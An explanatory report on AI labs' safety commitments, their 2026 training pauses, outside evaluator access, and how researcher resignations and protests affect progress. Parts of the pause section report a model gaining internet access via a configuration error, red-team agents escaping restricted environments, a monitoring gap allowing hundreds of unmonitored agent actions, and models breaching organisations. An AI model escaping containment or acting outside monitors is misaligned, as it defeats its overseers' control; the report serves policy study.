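In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple followed a year later. They promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals these can run the model. They also promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, with outside help, and to share information about risks with governments and each other, but they did not promise to slow down.

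*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws. The researchers looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

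The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The companies did best where keeping a promise was easy or good for business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also advertising. They averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them did not make models that produce either. On protecting model weights the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

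A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so it doesn't prove the company broke its promise. A company might protect its model weights well without saying how, and only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information. The scores may also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. And a company could earn points for things it would have done anyway.

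Information sharing matters most for a joint slowdown, because companies would need to tell each other and their governments about dangerous discoveries. Nine of the 16 companies showed that they shared information with other companies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing it with government. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes the agreements that earned the two companies that point, under which a government institute would receive major new models before and after their release.

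Testers with this kind of access may still be unable to finish their work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the UK AI Security Institute could not verify that the final version worked. OpenAI would still get the point on a scorecard based only on whether a company uses outside testers.

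Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments as well as the companies. The wording was vague, and the White House set up no way to monitor what the companies did. The researchers suggest that future signatories publish a report after six months describing what they have done about each promise.

Even a promise with an exact number is of little use if outsiders can't check it. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of its computing power to safety, but its former safety researcher Jan Leike said it had not done so. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded in 2024 by reaffirming the promise. Outsiders would need OpenAI's internal records to know whether it kept the promise.

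### What the companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds for risks that the company considered intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

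The leading Western labs did publish frameworks. A list on METR's *Updates* page includes policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The promise to stop is harder to assess, because each company chooses its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them and can rewrite them later, even when it is in danger of breaking its promise.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets two capability thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must do so during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the document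 "isn't much of a commitment".

In August 2026 OpenAI found that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on the model until it could meet stricter security controls, which is roughly what its Preparedness Framework requires. It also announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said it was making its safeguards tougher, and that may well be true. But a rival relying on OpenAI's thresholds would have learned that OpenAI could revise them just as its models reached them.

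### Safeguards that depend on the least careful rival

Some companies have also written their competitors into their policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would:

- rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed
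- publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment
- check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's

Google DeepMind also wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its decision to adopt the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

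Suppose that company A's safeguards block 95% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack and company B's block 90%. Company C then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block only 50%. B could drop to 60% and still be more protective than C. If A has a similar clause, it could drop to 65%. Both would have followed their policies, but C would in effect have set the standard for all three. C could do this without being a market leader, as long as the model it released was dangerous enough.

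OpenAI's third condition should limit this, but it is easiest to meet when a rival has been most reckless. If criminals can already get what they want from C, weakening B's safeguards adds little to the total risk. This is also the best argument for the clause, because B's strict safeguards would then mostly inconvenience honest customers.

The argument is much weaker for loss of control. Suppose B and C each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of their models. The chance that at least one of them does is 9.75%, so C's carelessness doesn't make B's safer. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between misuse and loss of control. A better version might let a company relax its safeguards against misuse when a rival releases a risky model, but not its safeguards against its own AI escaping.

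### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised more than its rivals. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to halting development if it could not make its models safe enough. In February 2026, it adopted a version under which it would no longer halt if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported.

Anthropic feared leaving AI development to less careful rivals, and it had also found that its original policy did not settle how much risk a given model posed. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility when Nathan Calvin criticised it.

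These reasons are sensible, but Anthropic could have foreseen most of them in 2023, when it already knew that it had competitors and that they might not stop. A promise to stop regardless of competitors is only useful if the company keeps it even when stopping turns out to be expensive. Calvin also objected to a second, weaker document, the "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally.

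The second document matters because California's AI law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it. A company that puts its stronger promises in a separate voluntary policy may be able to break them legally. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework for legal compliance in May, and said its internal practices under the Preparedness Framework went beyond current legal requirements.

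Anthropic now relies more on disclosure, publishing reports on the risks of its models and letting outsiders review them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR was able to publish these criticisms, so the disclosure was real, but a poor review does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

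Anthropic dropped its promise in February, the same month it first had models of Mythos's class, but it withheld Mythos from general release until June. The delay counts against the suspicion that it dropped the promise so that it could release such models. Anthropic behaved better than its new policy required. That is reassuring about the company but less so about the value of written policies, because a rival would have learned little from this one about what Anthropic was going to do.

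Companies could make their promises more useful to rivals by agreeing to give notice before withdrawing them. If Anthropic had to give six months' warning before weakening a commitment to pause, OpenAI could rely on the commitment for at least six months. Anthropic made no such arrangement in February, and nobody had asked it to.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies held back several times in 2026, for different reasons:

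| Company and date | What it held back | Why | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Mythos | The model's hacking ability | Release with stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, its largest planned run, and work on Astra | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Work resumed under stricter security |
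| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its own models had breached three organisations | Anthropic improved its security |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A model had reached the internet | OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it found |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next flagship model, for at least six weeks | More time for safety work | Decision due in January |

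OpenAI paused only some of its work in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, it stopped reinforcement learning aimed at preparing models for release and certain work that could run code or reach the internet. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's September account. Astra began to reach selected customers six days later.

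The second pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training after 11 days. It thought the test also showed that its monitors worked, because it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their actions.

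The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. Until then, rivals could have believed it was still paused, unless they had heard privately. The three-week delay was twice as long as the pause itself. It did no harm because no other company had stopped in return, but in a joint pause it would give a company enough time to gain a useful advantage.

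OpenAI also cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. OpenAI may have corrected the fault in the new model or become more willing to accept it. Running the same tests on both models would show which.

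None of these decisions was part of an agreement with a rival. Four of the five pauses followed an incident or a worrying discovery, when carrying on might also have brought lawsuits, angry customers and further attacks. They show that companies will accept some delay when they are worried about their own systems. Anthropic's November delay is closer to what supporters of pacing want, because no particular incident forced it. But Anthropic had not promised anyone that it would stop, and no other company had agreed to stop either.

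### The September accord and the evaluators

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* names them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. AP and Forbes reported that the companies had agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Like the 2023 commitments, it asks companies to check their work, not to slow it down. After two months, it is too early to judge most of it.

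Only the promise of outside evaluation can be judged so far. Altman had already promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had made the same promise before him, and it came close to keeping it when six METR employees started work in October, although it withheld customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, both companies had first sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

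OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It had proposed a broader survey.
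- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks that these are good partners doing valuable work, but that the programme does not keep Altman's promise. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An Anthropic employee can speak to METR much as they would to a colleague. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts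 Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noted that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord calls for independent assessments but apparently not for employee-like access, so OpenAI may be keeping its commitments under the accord while retreating from Altman's stronger pledge.

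Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that during his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors had to bargain for access that Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni has a dispute with the company, but the published terms support his account.

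Apollo's terms are still better than those METR had in the summer. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Apollo can now publish a conclusion that OpenAI dislikes. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects its findings. However, if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

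## Does losing researchers slow a company?

A resignation takes effect without anyone having to keep a promise. When a researcher leaves, the company loses her work unless someone or something else can do it. How much her departure slows the company therefore depends on how easily she can be replaced, which varies enormously from job to job.

### Who is hard to replace

In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland divided AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. They expected AI to automate the carrying out sooner, because it is easier to check whether code works than whether an experiment was worth running. They have since replaced the forecast, but the distinction still helps in judging how much a departure would slow a company. A junior engineer mostly carries out experiments that other people chose. If she leaves, a colleague with a good coding agent can probably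 take over most of her work fairly quickly.

A rare specialist decides how the company uses its computing power. In a hypothetical example, a team has enough chips for 60 large experiments a year, and under an experienced leader, one in five produces an improvement for the next model. If her successor's rate is one in six, the team finds ten improvements a year instead of twelve. Faster coding would not make up the difference, because the chips limit how many experiments the team can run.

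A safety researcher's departure may not delay the next model. But if her replacement worries less about the danger, as critics of quitting expect, the company loses someone who would have objected.

When one member of a team leaves, the others can tell a successor why the last training run failed, but if they all leave together, nobody is left to explain it. Skilled researchers are also scarce, as Scott Alexander stresses on Astral Codex Ten, which makes it even harder to replace many of them at once. But managers who don't value a team's work can close the team instead of replacing its members.

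### A rough estimate

Economists measure an input's importance by its elasticity, the percentage change in output when that input changes by 1% and the others stay the same. Suppose that research speed varies as the number of researchers to the power 0.4, with computing power fixed:

speed = (fraction of staff who remain)^0.4

If all staff are equally productive, a company that loses 10% of them becomes about 4% slower (0.9^0.4 ≈ 0.96). If it loses half, it becomes about 24% slower (0.5^0.4 ≈ 0.76).

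When researchers leave, a company's progress slows by a smaller percentage than its research staff shrinks, because the chips stay behind and each remaining researcher has more of them. Researchers also duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second copy of the same discovery is nearly worthless, so doubling the number of researchers need not double progress. For the same reason, losing half the researchers need not halve it.

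Nobody has measured the exponent directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an input's elasticity equals its share of spending if a company minimises its costs. It cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, which suggests an exponent of about 0.33. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses an exponent of about two thirds for computing power, which also leaves a third for labour. Both estimates for labour could be too low for today's labs. If a company wants to hire more top researchers but cannot find them, each one is worth more to it than it pays them.

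Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a higher exponent of 0.55 from Ryan Greenblatt, but it applies to how fast people work, not how many there are. Ten people working at double speed usually achieve more than twenty at normal speed, because the larger group has to coordinate more, so the exponent for headcount is probably lower.

| Exponent | If 10% leave | If half leave |
|---|---|---|
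| 0.33 | 3.5% slower | 21% slower |
| 0.40 | 4% slower | 24% slower |
| 0.55 | 6% slower | 32% slower |

The larger uncertainty is whether chips can take the place of people. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how the amount of computing per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Companies could easily substitute chips for people in one version of the analysis, but hardly at all in another, which allows for experiments growing along with the largest models. The data were patchy, and Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right.

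With their estimate for easy substitution, losing half the staff cuts speed by about 22%, close to the 24% above. If people and experiments have to stay in fixed proportions, the cut could be the full 50%, but only if the company was already short of people. A company that was short of chips might hardly slow down after a few departures. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed said the main limit on how much abundant AI labour could speed up progress was the time experiments take to run. One said tasks were already queuing for computing power.

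The estimate also changes if a few people do much of the work. Suppose a tenth of the researchers do half of it. If that tenth resigns, the company slows by 24%, as much as it would if all researchers were equally productive and half of them resigned. If the same number of their less productive colleagues resign instead, it slows by only about 2%. The number of resignations is therefore a poor guide to the slowdown unless we know who resigned.

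Replacements reduce the loss further. If 10% of staff leave and equally good replacements start six months later, the company loses about a week of progress, or about six weeks if half leave. Labs have been hiring fast enough to make replacement within six months plausible for ordinary jobs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a company that lost a tenth of its staff would return to its old size in five to eight weeks, although it would still be smaller than if nobody had left. New staff also need time to learn, and fast hiring doesn't help much if only a handful of people in the world can do the job.

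### Where the leavers go

If the 10% leave the industry, their employer slows by 4% and nobody else speeds up. If they join a rival of the same size, the rival speeds up by about 4%. The two companies together make almost exactly as much progress as before, but the rival gains about a month on the old employer every year. A researcher who quits a careful company and joins a careless one therefore helps shorten or reverse the careful company's lead.

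A new lab can add to the race because it brings in new money. Suppose the people who leave start a company with a tenth of their old employer's staff. Under the same formula, it could move about 40% as fast as the old company did before they left if it had the same computing power, and about 10% as fast if it had a tenth as much. How much a new lab speeds up the field therefore depends heavily on how much money investors will give its founders, and they have given famous researchers a great deal.

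In 2026 Meta reportedly offered top researchers packages worth up to $300 million over four years, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Companies also use pay to stop whole groups from leaving. The journalist Garrison Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017. Google raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

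AI companies already lose many of their staff each year. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, Anthropic loses about 11% of them a year and OpenAI about 18%. A walkout by a tenth of Anthropic's staff would equal roughly a year of ordinary departures. It would do more damage because everyone would leave on the same day, which is what a conditional resignation pledge is meant to achieve.

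Most ordinary employees who leave an AI company probably do little to slow the field, because many of them stay in it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that researchers often moved to rival labs or started their own ventures. SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI.

### What happened after earlier departures

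Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with nine other former OpenAI employees. Dario had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several of the others had worked on GPT-3. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, about 16 months after GPT-2, but it did not release GPT-4 until March 2023, almost three years later. The departures may have contributed to the longer gap, but GPT-4 was also a much bigger project and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, so we can't tell from the dates how much, if at all, the departures slowed the company.

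The founders' departure had a much clearer effect on the number of companies in the race. It added one, which by 2026 was level with OpenAI or ahead of it. Even if the departure delayed OpenAI by several months, it also created the competitor that now gives OpenAI the most reason to hurry.

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control superintelligent AI. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Gizmodo reported that two other members, Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders, had also left. OpenAI broke up the team and moved the remaining members to other groups. Four months after the leaders left, OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. There was no obvious slowdown, but we would hardly expect one, because most of the team had not been building the next model. Sutskever, however,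 had also been the company's chief scientist.

Leike moved to Anthropic and continued working on alignment there. Sutskever co-founded a new lab, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024. Its founders said they would release no product until they had built a safe superintelligence, and investors gave them $1 billion within three months. The lab takes no customers from OpenAI, so it puts little pressure on OpenAI to release models early. But both companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they compete for the same researchers and chips. If OpenAI feared that Sutskever was close to success, it would have another reason to hurry. Safe Superintelligence has lost people too, including Daniel Gross, its co-founder and chief executive, whom Meta hired in 2025.

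xAI's losses were much more complete. Elon Musk started the company in 2023 with eleven co-founders, and by 28 March 2026 all of them had reportedly left. They included Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, and Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining. Kyle Kosic had gone to OpenAI, Igor Babuschkin had started a venture capital firm and Greg Yang had left for health reasons, according to Fortune. None of these three moves created another frontier lab, though Kosic's gave a rival an experienced head of infrastructure.

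xAI is the best candidate for a company that departures slowed. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) quotes Musk as writing in March that xAI "was not built right first time around". The Next Web reported that he also admitted its coding tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*, reported that the company's biggest AI project had stalled.

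But poor progress may have caused the departures instead. Jimmy Ba reportedly resigned amid tension over demands to improve the models. SpaceX had also just bought xAI, and Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that Musk reorganised the staff into four areas within days of Wu and Ba leaving. The tension, the purchase or the reorganisation could have disrupted research. A company can lose every founding researcher and stay in the race if it has resources like xAI's, which still included SpaceX's money and more than 200,000 advanced chips in its Colossus supercomputer. xAI was important enough in September to sign the White House accord.

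### When safety staff leave

People who fear AI are more likely to work on safety, so resignations over the danger might come mainly from safety teams. Suppose a lab has 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and the exponent of 0.4 applies to each group separately. If 50 capabilities researchers resign, capabilities research slows by about 2%. If 50 safety researchers resign instead, safety research slows by 24%, about ten times as much, because the safety team is much smaller.

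This calculation exaggerates the harm if the researchers who leave continue their safety work elsewhere, as Leike did. An outside evaluator such as METR might even give them more freedom to publish. But they may lose access to the newest models, and the company loses people who knew enough to notice a problem and cared enough to object. It also loses the other work they did as well as research. Tomek Korbak, for example, handled OpenAI's technical contact with METR before his dismissal.

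Losing safety staff could slow a company's releases if it refused to release a model before safety testing was finished. Companies don't reliably do this. OpenAI, for example, released Astra without a clear verdict from its outside testers. A company willing to do that will probably respond to a shortage of testers by testing less.

The race might slow a little if researchers stopped doing the kind of safety work that also makes models easier to sell. But if researchers who study long-term alignment or check their employer's claims leave, they probably harm safety at the company more than they slow capabilities. The case for leaving to slow the race is much stronger for someone who runs pretraining.

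### Is AI workers' power near its peak?

Lovely thinks that researchers can't yet be replaced and that, without legislation, their labour is one of the main ways to shape what the industry does. But they are building systems to replace themselves. If they succeed, he argues, they will lose their leverage before everyone else does.

The companies' own figures suggest automation is moving quickly. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Anthropic comparison, in which its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for the 2025 Claude models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

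Writing eight times as much code speeds up research by much less than eight times. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, each becomes 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive in Kwa's simplest model. With the exponent of 0.55 and no extra chips, the company's research then goes 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. Kwa's central estimate for each researcher is lower, around 2.5, because AI may write longer code than people do, or code that hardly matters. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his method. Staff surveys are even less reliable. In a 2025 METR study, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

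These gains don't necessarily make researchers easier to replace. If AI lets each researcher do the work of 2.5 people, a company that loses ten researchers loses the work of 25. It can do without them only when AI works well without anyone directing it. In April Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Cunningham and colleagues also report that models often failed at complex debugging.

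AI could even increase researchers' power for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that complement each other, so that doing more of one cannot fully make up for neglecting another. As AI improves, people are needed for a shrinking share of the tasks. In an extreme case, AI does nine tenths of the tasks almost instantly and people must do the rest. If all the researchers move to that last tenth, the company goes ten times as fast. If half of them leave, it goes only five times as fast, a 50% loss of speed instead of the 24% in the earlier estimate.

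On this view, researchers would have the most leverage shortly before AI could do the last of their tasks, and would then lose it fairly suddenly. Engineers who mainly write code would lose it sooner than people who choose experiments. So Mythos's 64% is a more worrying sign for senior researchers than the eightfold increase in code. But the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If a shortage of chips were already delaying experiments, researchers would have less leverage than the model implies, even while some tasks still needed them.

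Nobody knows how soon this will happen. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold productivity gain, and Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points since early 2025. Even if the engineers were right, productivity rose by only about 9% per point. That figure has probably been rising, so it shouldn't reassure researchers much. Companies also have a reason besides speed to replace researchers with AIs, which, as Trammell notes, will presumably not be tempted to leave and start a competitor.

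## Do resignations and staff protests change decisions?

A company that can replace the people who leave may still change its plans because it fears bad publicity, trouble with hiring or new laws. It is hard to tell when a protest has had this effect, because companies seldom explain why they gave in and usually face other pressures at the same time. The table compares five cases from AI companies with two in which scientists in other fields refused certain work.

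| Case | Demand | Who acted | What they could withhold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Drop a Pentagon AI contract | About 4,000 signed a letter and about a dozen resigned | Scarce AI skills | Google let the contract expire |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Bring back Sam Altman | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Nearly all the company's labour | He returned within five days |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Freedom to criticise the company after leaving | One man refused to sign, and others leaked documents | His silence | OpenAI dropped the terms |
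| Anthropic and OpenAI, February 2026 | No clear demand at Anthropic; a rethink of advertising at OpenAI | Two researchers resigned | Their own labour | No visible change |
| Google, 2026 | Keep its AI out of classified military work | Hundreds signed a letter | Scarce AI skills, but far fewer people | The deal went ahead |
| Genetics, 1974–75 | Postpone certain experiments | Eleven scientists appealed and the field complied | The experiments themselves | The pause lasted until a conference agreed on rules |
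| Missile defence, 1985–86 | Refuse the programme's money | About 6,500 scientists | University research | The programme continued |

### Google and the Pentagon

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Employees wrote a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI weapons.

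The protest clearly mattered. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. But giving way cost Google little. It had told employees that the contract was worth $9 million, less than an hour of its revenue, although leaked emails suggested the work could grow to $250 million a year. The staff ended Google's involvement in Maven, but the Pentagon found other contractors and the project continued.

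In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI weapons. When staff protested against the classified deal in April 2026, well under 1% of the workforce signed, compared with about 5% in 2018. Google also had more to lose by refusing than in 2018. Its rivals were selling models to the military, and earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to give up limits on military use. We can't tell whether the smaller protest or the greater risk of refusing mattered more.

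### The threat that brought back Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned.

The board could believe this threat because the signers had little to lose by carrying it out. They said Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology, so the signers could have continued much the same work there. Staying looked riskier because OpenAI would have been worth far less without its leader or most of its researchers, and employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued it at about $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, but without the letter the board might have resisted them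 for longer.

The directors were responsible for checking on Altman. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* lists later allegations by one of them, Helen Toner, that Altman had several times given the board false information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, and had misled other directors to try to push her out. Staff had not heard these allegations when they signed. Their threat, the most effective in the industry's history, restored Altman as chief executive and weakened the board that could have restrained him.

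Employees who want a slowdown could not easily copy OpenAI's staff, because a competitor would gladly hire those staff to build the same models but has no commercial reason to pay people not to build them.

### One refusal to sign

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Leavers who refused could lose equity they had already earned. He refused, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox reported the terms in May. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. Within about a week, OpenAI told former staff it would not enforce them.

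Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI and had no more labour to withhold, but the company still wanted his silence, which only he could give. He also had help from the people who leaked the documents and from Jan Leike, who resigned and criticised OpenAI's safety culture in the same week as the Vox report. Legal doubts about the terms may have hastened the reversal, which did not require OpenAI to delay or change any model.

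This small concession left Kokotajlo free to speak about OpenAI, and by the autumn of 2026 he was giving evidence to a Senate subcommittee and the New York City Council.

### Two resignations in February 2026

On 9 February Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a resignation letter. Tech Brew (2026) reported that he worried about several "interconnected crises", not just AI, and felt constant pressure to put aside what mattered most. He planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced in the New York Times that she had resigned over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. Users had confided freely in the chatbot, and she feared that OpenAI would follow Facebook's path.

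Sharma did not ask Anthropic for anything it could simply grant. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause later that month, so his letter did not make the company more cautious about its commitments. Hitzig made a specific complaint in a famous newspaper, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have abandoned advertising. Giving up advertising would have cost OpenAI revenue for years, whereas changing its exit terms had cost it very little.

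### Why Coxon's resignation spread

Jacob Coxon's warning in September resembled several earlier ones but drew far more views. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) reported 6.1 million views for Leike's 2024 post and about a million in 48 hours for Sharma's letter. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* put Coxon's total at more than 170 million after about a week. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods and count views rather than people.

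In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) writes that earlier warnings held the attention of people who already worried about AI and then faded. During 2026, the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's announcement of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, persuaded more outsiders that AI might affect them, so by September a warning could spread further. Lambert adds that fear spreads easily because it is a simple story.

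Lambert also thinks Coxon had some help. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and a long interview with Kokotajlo on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon asked safety groups to amplify his post. He calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and considers it normal practice. He thinks nobody, including Coxon, knew how far the post would spread. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, so he is not defending Coxon as an ally.

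Lichtenberg gives more weight to anger about data centres, the huge buildings that house AI companies' chips. Polls found that opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, as Sharma's letter appeared. By September, Gallup and the Economist/YouGov both found that at least 71% of people opposed having a data centre nearby. Lichtenberg also suggests that chance played a part. People find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, and they repeat it to others, a process the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A cascade can spread a true warning or a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right.

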